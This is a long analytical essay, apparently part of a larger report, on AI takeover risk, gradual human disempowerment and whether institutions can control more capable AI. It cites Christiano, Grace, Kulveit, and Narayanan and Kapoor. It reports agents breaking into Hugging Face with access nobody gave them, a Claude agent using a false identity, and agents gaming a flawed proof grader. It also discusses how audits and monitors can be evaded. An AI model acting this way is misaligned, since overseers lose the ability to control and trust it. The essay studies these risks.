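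Christiano told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if nothing slows development, and that people would quite likely lose control at some point during such a rapid rise. He argued that developers might then want to delay, but that this could hand the lead to a rival because their security is too weak to stop someone stealing the systems or the methods behind them. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

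These numbers are one expert's judgement and do not come from a model that others can check. They also don't imply that superintelligence would necessarily lead to takeover. Christiano puts the risk of takeover within a year at about 10%, or significantly more if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

### Whether capability becomes power

Bostrom's case assumes that a large enough lead in intelligence brings control. Grace questions this by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of people discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. By this reasoning, an AI system somewhat more intelligent than any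 person could contribute a great deal to a large project but could not outdo a whole society.

The workforce that Chan and colleagues describe is much more like a society than a single genius. It has millions of members, and improving the underlying model can upgrade them all at once. Grace herself thinks the total amount of AI thinking matters. If AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but if they matched a million human civilisations, they probably could. A slow rise from one level to the other would give people decades of experience dealing with AI systems that try to gain power, but a fast rise would not.

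Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and trust. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". AI systems may have no right to own property, and the money they earn may go to their owners. Most goals also give no practical reason to take over the world. Grace gives the example of wanting romance, because there are better ways to find it than conquering the universe.

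One reply is that people differ too little in intelligence for these comparisons to apply to superintelligence. Grace answers that the human range can be wide. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, whereas Go programs crossed the professional range in about a year. The time AI takes to cross the human range probably varies by skill, and nobody knows how long it would take for skills such as political strategy.

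An AI's lack of rights also does little to protect humans if the AI can take what it needs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used access nobody had given them. METR, which investigated the incident, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, so even a modest goal led them to seize resources. As the capability gap widens, taking power becomes easier and could start to make sense for AIs with a wider range of goals.

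Still, controlling a country is much harder than breaking into a company's computers, because people run the army, the courts and the power stations. An AI system would need people it could pay, deceive or threaten, or machines that could replace them. It would have much less to do if people had already handed most of these jobs to AI systems.

### The comparison with other species

Hinton told the Toronto audience that nature has few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. He compared the task to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls the underlying reasoning the "second species argument". The argument is that people dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. On this view, AI will in effect be a species that does both better than people, so it will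 dominate them. Bostrom's example was the gorilla, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

Among other animals, however, the more intelligent species do not reliably dominate the less intelligent. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and argues that people owe their success more to sharing and storing knowledge than to any one person's intelligence. AI Impacts adds that powerful countries often control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence.

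People and AI systems might compete for electricity and land, whereas elephants and gnats rarely want the same things. The argument about shared knowledge may even favour AI, since Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded information and coordinating. The countries that regained their independence had first lost control, often for generations.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that people design AI systems, test them, choose which ones to copy and own the buildings they run in, while gorillas did none of this with human beings. The gorilla's situation shows that a less capable species can lose control of its future without anyone wishing it harm, but not how likely this is when the less capable side builds the other.

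Hinton also named an exception to his rule at a 2025 conference, where he said that a baby can control its mother. This works because the mother cares about the baby, so she uses her greater ability to help it.

### Whether a faster AI has to be a threat

If an AI system pursues what people intend, improving faster than they do makes it more useful to them. Such a system would report its own faults and accept correction however capable it became. Its values would not have to be perfect. Grace argues that people's values already differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. Image generators learned from examples what faces look like and almost never leave out the nose, and she suggests that training could perhaps teach AI systems human values equally well.

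But unlike an image generator, a system capable of planning might have a reason to hide its mistakes. Grace accepts that if a system only pretends to share its trainers' values, its real values could be almost anything. Developers can also check a generated face by looking at it, but they cannot safely test how a system would behave once it was strong enough to resist correction, which is the behaviour that matters most. The Claude agent's false identity shows that an AI system can deceive people to complete a task. Bostrom's argument does not require the agent to want power for its own sake, and the incident does not show that it did.

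Grace also doubts that many AI systems would have goals distant enough to make gathering power worthwhile. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. Companies have little reason to train AI for goals a century away, but they do want it to complete longer tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely finish research work that would take its staff days. Tasks of that length are still far too short for a takeover today. If AI progress sped up enough, however, a system might be able to gain substantial power within months, and a goal only months away could then make gathering power worthwhile. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but saw no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

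Good aims also have to survive each round of improvement. Suppose that each generation of AI systems trains the next and has a 99% chance of passing on the right aims. If nobody finds and repairs a failure along the way, the chance that the aims are still right after 20 generations is 82%. With a 95% chance at each step, it is 36%. Faster improvement leaves less time to check each generation, even if it takes no more generations to reach a given level of capability. Patel summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion, but the early generations would have to be trustworthy enough to do that work.

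Events can move too fast for people to keep up even when AI systems are aligned with their users. Two rival armies could each have obedient AI systems and still face a crisis that moves faster than either government can follow. Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. A few people in charge of the leading system could then escape everyone else's control, even though the system obeyed them perfectly.

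Obedient systems would at least stop when their users told them to, so a government that found it could not keep up with events could order a pause. It might still refuse to if it feared that its rivals would carry on.

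## The case that people hand over control step by step

Even if no AI system takes control from people, they could still lose it by handing over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take back the ones that matter. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capability and without AI systems coordinating to gain power.

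### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. They attribute this partly to voting, strikes and boycotts, but more to the less visible fact that none of these systems could run without people. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them.

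If AI does people's work better or more cheaply, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to treat them well. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would gain little from educating its citizens or listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its money from a source such as oil and can ignore much of its population. An automated army might not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers can. AI systems could also keep spreading an ideology after the people it harmed were gone.

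Losing influence in one of these areas can speed up the loss in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades. A solution can also create a new weakness. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* calls it a "shell game" to count on one system to repair another when AI would make all of them less reliant on people at the same time.

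The result might look like prosperity. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but make a smaller share of economic decisions. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford even necessities.

### Why better deciders receive more decisions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives a simpler reason to expect a handover. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, which can mean that they think better, work faster or cost less. People therefore give them most decisions where competence matters. The systems may also manipulate the situation to gain decisions that nobody meant to give them. People then no longer control the future.

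Shareholder voting may be an early case. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) found that when shareholders' votes matched an AI model's recommendations, share prices and long-term company performance were better. Proxy advisers, the firms that investors pay for voting advice, did not improve on the AI's guidance. According to the Directors' Institute, JPMorgan dropped its outside proxy advisers in January 2026 and told its staff to decide votes with the help of in-house AI tools. The staff still decide, but Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote boards need to rethink governance* (2026) points out that much of the judgement moves into the choice of training data and the model's weighting of each factor, which outsiders can hardly see.

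AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that people already use software far superior to them without losing power. Which decisions people delegate matters more than how many, as with the delivery company that lets its drivers choose their own lanes. Delegating shareholder votes is more worrying than delegating lane changes, because shareholders use their votes to choose the people who run companies.

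*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives a reason why delegated decisions might drift away from what people want. Trial and error works well for training a system towards an easily measured goal, such as fewer reported crimes, but badly for a goal such as preventing crime, because the system could also reduce reports by suppressing complaints. People would correct the first such failures, but the systems would eventually become too complex for them to do so, and nobody could point to the moment when things went wrong. For example, investors might own increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, while their AI advisers merely persuaded them that they had succeeded.

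Christiano called this gradual handover "going out with a whimper", and thought it could prepare the way for a sudden takeover. Training might also produce systems that seek influence and behave well for as long as good behavior gains them more of it. Once people depended on such systems everywhere, a war or a serious cyberattack could make many of them fail at once, leaving people no way to recover. The gradual handover and the takeover in Bostrom's account could therefore be two stages of the same catastrophe.

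### Two insurers

Competition can force a company to hand over control even if it would rather not. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to settle claims, and each mistake costs the insurer $500 on average. One insurer pays an employee $15 to review each decision, which catches 80% of the mistakes, while the other doesn't review any decisions.

| AI error rate | Review saves, per claim | Review costs, per claim | Result for the insurer that reviews |
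|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | $15 | $25 better off |
| 5% | $20 | $15 | $5 better off |
| 2.5% | $10 | $15 | $5 worse off |
| 1.25% | $5 | $15 | $10 worse off |

At first, the careful insurer makes more money. Review stops paying for itself once the error rate drops below 3.75%, which happens in about 17 months if the rate halves every year and in less than six if it halves every four months. If insurers usually earn $10 a claim, the careful one makes no profit at an error rate of 1.25% and loses money below that. Each advance in AI reduces the value of human review but not its price. Where customers also want quick answers, the delay from review adds to its cost, for the reason Amdahl's law describes.

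The careful insurer could check just one claim in 50. This would cost only 30 cents per claim on average and would still show whether the system was getting worse. So the first kind of control that competition removes is a person's approval of each action. Keeping the ability to correct or stop the system costs less, but it requires people who can still settle claims by hand, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to be less likely to train for work they think AI will soon do.

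The table also counts only the mistakes the insurer pays for. If the system wrongly rejects a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer gains, so it has little reason to look for such mistakes unless the law makes them expensive.

The change could come suddenly even if AI improves smoothly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models industries in which firms can combine people and machines. In one case, firms gradually reduce the human share of their work. In the other, the industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, and the all-human firms all disappear at once when AI production becomes cheaper. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if the people in them had let the AI's values replace their own.

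### The handover inside AI companies

AI companies are delegating more of their work to AI. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that they intend to reduce human involvement in their research, even after the attack on Hugging Face. In the near future that Piper describes, hundreds of thousands of agents do the research, and the people in charge read AI-written reports about it, each arriving before they have finished the last. Their staff could not monitor so many agents, so the companies would have to rely on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. Piper thinks most people do not know about this plan and would try to stop it if they did.

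Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures show how much work they have handed to AI. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes. Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Fewer researchers were going to the sessions where colleagues helped them fix their experiments, and one team had stopped holding these sessions.

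OpenAI's figures also show that people still do a lot. They set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Piper says the plan is to automate AI research "next spring", but OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is March 2028. The company says the system will work under human supervision.

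Piper's title therefore overstates the evidence. The companies plan to stop directing each step of the research, but they say they will keep the power to correct and stop it. They may fail to keep that power, because the people who hold it will know less and less about the work.

Competition helps explain why they go ahead anyway. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this does not mean greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said in a joint statement that summer that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's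 dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped.

### Whether owners and voters could take power back

People can depend on AI without losing power permanently. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Company owners and voters have the best chance of restoring it.

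*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they will still own property. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition gives owners no reason to let AI systems own property, since an owner can let AI run a business entirely and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it heavily. The critique concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge.

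That would answer the claim that all of humanity loses control, but it would do little for people who own almost nothing. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* makes a similar point about AI companies, where senior executives and officials would probably keep their roles in overseeing AI longest, while skilled staff would lose their influence. That would weaken a check on the people above them, since staff can now object or resign.

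Owning something also does not guarantee control over it. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that many small investors hold shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them with limited insight into what the investors want. These investors lost much of their say long before AI and could take it back only with a lot of effort. AI might help them, since a system that knew an investor's preferences could represent them in thousands of votes, but it would help less if the investor couldn't tell whether it was doing so faithfully.

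The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that voters have more ways to resist than the theory of gradual disempowerment allows. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lose jobs or status usually organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, though with little lasting effect, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. The people whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Countries also differ, and the European Union's stronger worker protections may help it absorb the shock. Jedlička does not expect a smooth or peaceful outcome, and thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

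But a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Christiano expected countries that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily, which would pressure their voters to give in. The history of rentier states suggests that timing matters. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one after the oil money arrived, so strong institutions can survive when a government no longer gets most of its money from its citizens' work. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as judges, officials and soldiers, and AI could eventually replace them too.

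### Whether honest AI advisers would warn people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that leaders would let a disaster happen if they had aligned AI systems to advise them. Truthful and highly capable assistants could tell the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies where their policies were heading. A group this small should be able to reach an agreement, especially since its members would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish cheating. A problem that develops slowly also leaves time to study it and respond. On this view, handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even increase people's control over events, because the AI would be better at getting them what they wanted.

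Such a warning might not change what the two insurers do. An honest AI adviser could tell each of them that their industry was losing the ability to check its own decisions, but the first insurer to bring back full review would still lose money. Both would need a rule that applied to everyone, and the adviser could help draft one but could not make their rivals accept it. OpenAI has already had a similar warning from a human adviser. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He called for international coordination and meanwhile kept OpenAI's research on the same course.

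People might also choose advisers that tell them what they want to hear. The critique itself describes a possible world in which most people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and in which they dismiss warnings from those who use truthful systems. Even people who wanted honest advice might not recognise it. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews and references would not help the child much, because a dishonest candidate could do as well in them as an honest one.

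A system can also gain power just by giving advice. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), this happens as its user stops second-guessing it. A safety test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but it would miss the influence the system gains later. Even good advice can add to that influence, because a user who has never caught the system in a mistake has little reason to keep checking its answers.

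The "whimper" might also leave people little time to study the problem and respond. In the comments on his essay, Christiano wrote that the slow phase might last only about a year before a takeover by machines. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, doubted that a half-aligned world could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and that people who had already lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything else.

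In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to lose control even if each AI system is aligned with its user, because people would keep choosing to give AI more power. The disagreement is over whether many AI systems that each serve one person or company would together serve everyone. For that to happen, the systems would have to help their users make binding agreements with rivals, and the users would have to want those agreements while they could still enforce them.

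### Whether a slow handover needs faster improvement

If human and AI abilities improved at the same rate from now on, AI would stay behind people wherever it is behind today, but people would still have reasons to delegate wherever it is already better or cheaper. Even if AI's error rate stayed at 2.5%, the careful insurer would keep losing $5 per claim to its rival. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI capabilities stop improving, because companies have only begun to use existing systems. AI could also become cheaper without becoming more capable, which would make it worth using for more tasks.

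In a rentier state, income from oil can free the government from depending on its people, even though no AI is involved and an oil well does not become more intelligent. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe requires a substitute for human work, but the substitute does not have to keep improving.

Faster improvement still makes a handover more likely. Today's AI cannot replace most soldiers, judges or voters, and it would have to improve relative to people before it could fill enough of their roles that institutions no longer needed them. Faster improvement also leaves people less time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies took decades to learn to deal with spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. A slower handover would give voters more elections in which to object, but also more time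 to get used to the change. Stopping AI progress after the handover would not give people their influence back, because institutions would still have the machines that replaced them.

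## The case that institutions keep control of more capable agents

Hospital managers employ surgeons whose operations they could not perform, and elected ministers command generals who could overpower them. People who expect institutions to keep control of AI argue from such cases that control depends on rules about who may do what and a way to enforce them, not on the controller being more capable. If such rules can also bind AI systems, the wide capability gap in line 2 of the speed argument would not necessarily give those systems the power described in line 3.

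The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and treat it separately from capability, which they accept will probably keep growing indefinitely. Preventing a loss of control then means either keeping capable systems from gaining much power or making sure that powerful systems have the right aims, which is called alignment. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that the first is possible, so they work on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is possible and focus on limiting power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

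Suppose an AI system checks a company's accounts and drafts its payments, but the bank releases money only when a named employee signs. A better model will find more errors in the accounts, but it still can't release money by itself. It could do so only if the company let it sign or if it tricked the employee into signing. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction is important because most institutional controls include a person whom a persuasive system could try to fool.

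### How the weaker side keeps control

The most direct way to control an agent is to limit what it can access. Security engineers call this "least privilege", which means giving each user or program access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor would also make actions reversible and add fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. These limits can work even if nobody understands how the agent thinks. But a more capable agent is better at finding gaps in them, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of their test and into Hugging Face. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, because an assistant may need to open a customer's file to answer that customer's question.

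Institutions also divide powers so no single agent can complete a dangerous action. A bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer. If each wrongly approves one bad transfer in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in 10,000. Two copies of the same AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, and if these were identical, the second approval would add nothing. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people could steer even superintelligent-level AI through authority, delegation, accountability and review. Organisations already run ambitious projects this way without controlling what their staff privately think.

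An auditor does not have to work as fast as the agent. Suppose 1% of an agent's decisions are bad, and an auditor who can recognise a bad decision checks 300 at random. The auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the agent has made ten thousand decisions or ten million. If only one decision in 10,000 is bad, the chance drops to 3%. Random audits therefore catch common faults but usually miss rare ones, which is a serious weakness if a single fault could be catastrophic. They also work less well if the agent can tell which decisions the auditor will check, or if its work becomes too difficult for the auditor to judge.

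Liability puts pressure on the people who deploy AI to review its decisions. The careful insurer in the earlier example lost $5 per claim by reviewing decisions once the AI's error rate fell to 2.5%. If courts made each uncaught mistake cost $1,000 instead of $500, review at that error rate would save $20 per claim and still cost $15, leaving the insurer $5 better off. But doubling the penalty only keeps review worthwhile for one more halving of the error rate, so review would lose money again below about 1.9%. As the AI improved, courts would have to keep raising damages, or the law could require a certain amount of review.

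Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if a company makes a person approve every AI decision, it will usually lose to less careful rivals, or the person will end up approving everything without looking. They expect regulation to stop this competition at a safer point, as it did for steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Their recent example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for its caution, led the industry. Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause Waymo's success, though four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample.

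Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of regulation working badly. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, but researchers still argue over which harms recommendation algorithms caused. Liability also does little if the damage is greater than the company can pay. They acknowledge that a company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation.

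When agents compete, people who distrust one can turn to another. A client who suspects a lawyer of overcharging can ask a second lawyer, who may be glad to expose it. AI agents could compete harder than lawyers, since a customer can start a new copy in minutes, while a lawyer takes years to train. This protection would be weaker if the competing agents were copies of one model and covered for each other.

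In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that robots' values matter less than whether people and robots accept the same law as a good enough way to settle disputes. Robots that get what they want mainly by trading, he thought, would not resort to predation or revolution. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared people in a later era of vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, since they would then have their own reasons to uphold it.

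However, a society can protect its own members' property and deny that protection to others. In 1823, the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. Settlers kept enforcing property rights among themselves while they took over the continent. Robots that no longer gained from trading with people might likewise protect only one another's property.

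*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, adds that an AI that cared about people would in principle do far more for them than one that only traded with them. Developers could also try to make respect for the law one of an AI system's aims, a law-first approach to alignment that Boeglin (2026) proposes in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*.

### What economists know about more capable agents

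Economists study delegation as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Because the principal can't see everything the agent does, the agent can sometimes earn more than the work would otherwise be worth. Economists call the extra an agency rent.

Suppose a car repair succeeds 90% of the time if the mechanic is careful and 60% of the time if not, and taking care costs the mechanic effort worth $30. The owner sees only whether the repair worked, and pays a bonus if it did. Care raises the chance of earning the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $100 to make care worthwhile. A careful mechanic then earns $90 on average for $30 of effort, a rent of $60. The owner can gain control without learning to repair cars, by having the workshop inspected. If inspections cut a careless mechanic's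 chance of earning the bonus to 30%, a $50 bonus is enough, and the rent falls to $15.

Hanson relied on this kind of research in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano's warning about influence-seeking AI systems. He argued that the warning did not fit what economists know about agency failures. Agents in economic models often earn rents, but these rents are usually modest and do not ruin the principal.

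But the models leave out much of what makes AI dangerous. Most assume that someone will enforce the contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, objected that agents do betray their principals "when they can get away with it". He concluded that Hanson's argument depends entirely on whether institutions or rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position.

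Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The car owner knows the mechanic might be careless, but doesn't have to consider whether the mechanic could use the car's software to empty the owner's bank account. An AI much more capable than its user might find an action the user never imagined, and a model that leaves out such actions can't rule them out.

Economists have also built very few models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They more often study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results, so findings about human employees may not carry over to AI. Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large rents either, because AI systems that kept a small margin on millions of jobs could gradually gain more influence than people. The models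 don't predict what the AI systems would do with that influence.

Principal-agent theory can still help people design controls for AI. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, use it to work out who might be liable when someone delegates a task to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals of its own. It argues that economists who design rules for self-interested agents had already defined the kinds of scheming that AI researchers now describe. Even with those definitions, users would need to detect scheming and be able to stop it.

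### Companies as a test of the argument

Companies are the most familiar example of agents more capable than any one person. Nobody could build an airliner alone, but Boeing and Airbus build them routinely, and governments still inspect and fine both. If people can control companies, perhaps they can control AI systems too. But companies have at least three weaknesses that AI systems may lack.

First, companies are made of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. In the early nineteenth century, the East India Company ruled much of India with a private army of more than 200,000 soldiers. Parliament could still change the company's charter, and it took over the company's territories in 1858. It could do this partly because the company's directors and senior officers were British and answered to British law. The people of India had no such power over the company.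 AI agents may sometimes report each other, but they have no families to protect and do not fear prison.

Second, a company that wants ten times as many engineers has to recruit and train people for years, which gives regulators time to notice. An AI developer can run ten times as many copies of an agent just by adding computers.

Third, companies depend on human courts to enforce their contracts and prove that they own their factories. Most AI systems today depend on people in a similar way, since they run on computers that people own and pay for. But an AI system that stole computing power would not need a court to defend its claim to that power.

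Narayanan accepts that AI in charge of companies would be dangerous. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a machine-learning conference keynote, he called a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He wants policy to prevent this but expects that to be hard. His view therefore depends on people protecting their institutions while those institutions still need people.

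### Rules that act at machine speed

When agents act faster than people can respond, institutions can write a rule in advance and let a machine enforce it, as stock exchanges already do. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index was at one point down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Much of the drop came within minutes, and the index soon recovered most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated high-frequency trading probably played a part.

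No person could have judged the situation fast enough to stop the fall, but software at the exchange that traded the main stock-index futures contract automatically halted trading for five seconds. The contract's price then steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In June, regulators introduced a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes.

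The people who wrote these rules needed authority over the exchanges and a limit that a simple program could check. They did not have to be faster or better at trading than the machines. Such rules can still go wrong, because traders take them into account. China introduced automatic halts for its whole stock market in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days. Critics said investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.

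In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, researchers gave 100 AI agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). The agents could message each other and shared a library of every proof that an automatic grader had accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced this, and the grader had a flaw.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off an unproved conjecture as a trivial statement. The library showed accepted work to everyone, so the trick spread, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. About 14% of the agents cheated. Around a quarter objected by checking others' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints, but they did not stop the cheating from spoiling the contest.

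The proportion of agents that objected is encouraging for anyone hoping AI agents will police each other. But an objection helps only if someone with the power to act receives it in time, and a supervisor who checked every half hour could have missed the whole collapse. An automatic halt might have helped, though its threshold would have been hard to set. The agents got through the last 34 problems at only about twice the earlier rate, so a sudden burst of solutions might not have been large enough to trigger it.

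The trading halts also had a simpler task than the grader, because they responded directly to the sudden price movements that regulators wanted to limit. The grader had to determine whether a proof was genuine, and the agents found something else that it would accept. Automatic rules are therefore most promising for things a machine can measure directly, such as how much money an agent has spent, and less reliable for judging whether an agent has done its work honestly.

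### Whether institutions have enough time

Even good institutions need time to write rules and repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to have this time because adoption is slower than invention. A laboratory may invent a better AI method in months, but companies then have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI, so how fast capabilities improve matters less than it seems to.

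Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners had replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout. The large gains came once they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI adoption also looked slower when Narayanan and Kapoor measured how much people used it rather than how many people used it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

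Dangerous tasks usually take longest to automate, because mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. A self-driving car can't learn by crashing a million times, and the technology took more than two decades to develop. Hospitals had a similar problem with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use, partly because it had learned to look for antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed.

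AI companies have adopted AI much faster than this. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to write most of its code. Narayanan said in his July keynote that the slowest stage, in which organisations reorganise around a technology, had not really begun even in software engineering. Both can be true, since a company can automate a large share of its coding before it has worked out how to supervise the result. Accidents would then be more likely.

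AI can also do harm before anyone adopts it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not working for a customer, so slow adoption did nothing to prevent the attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption either. They propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, schools and hospitals could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Their original essay leaves out military AI, where pressure from rivals may be strongest and mistakes may be hardest to reverse.

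The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow adoption but argues that they underestimate how much AI could change human life. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still doubt that this would produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. For instance, a better algorithm doesn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for ten years. Such limits are a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but a weaker reason to expect it in hacking, where an agent can test its ideas on a computer in seconds.

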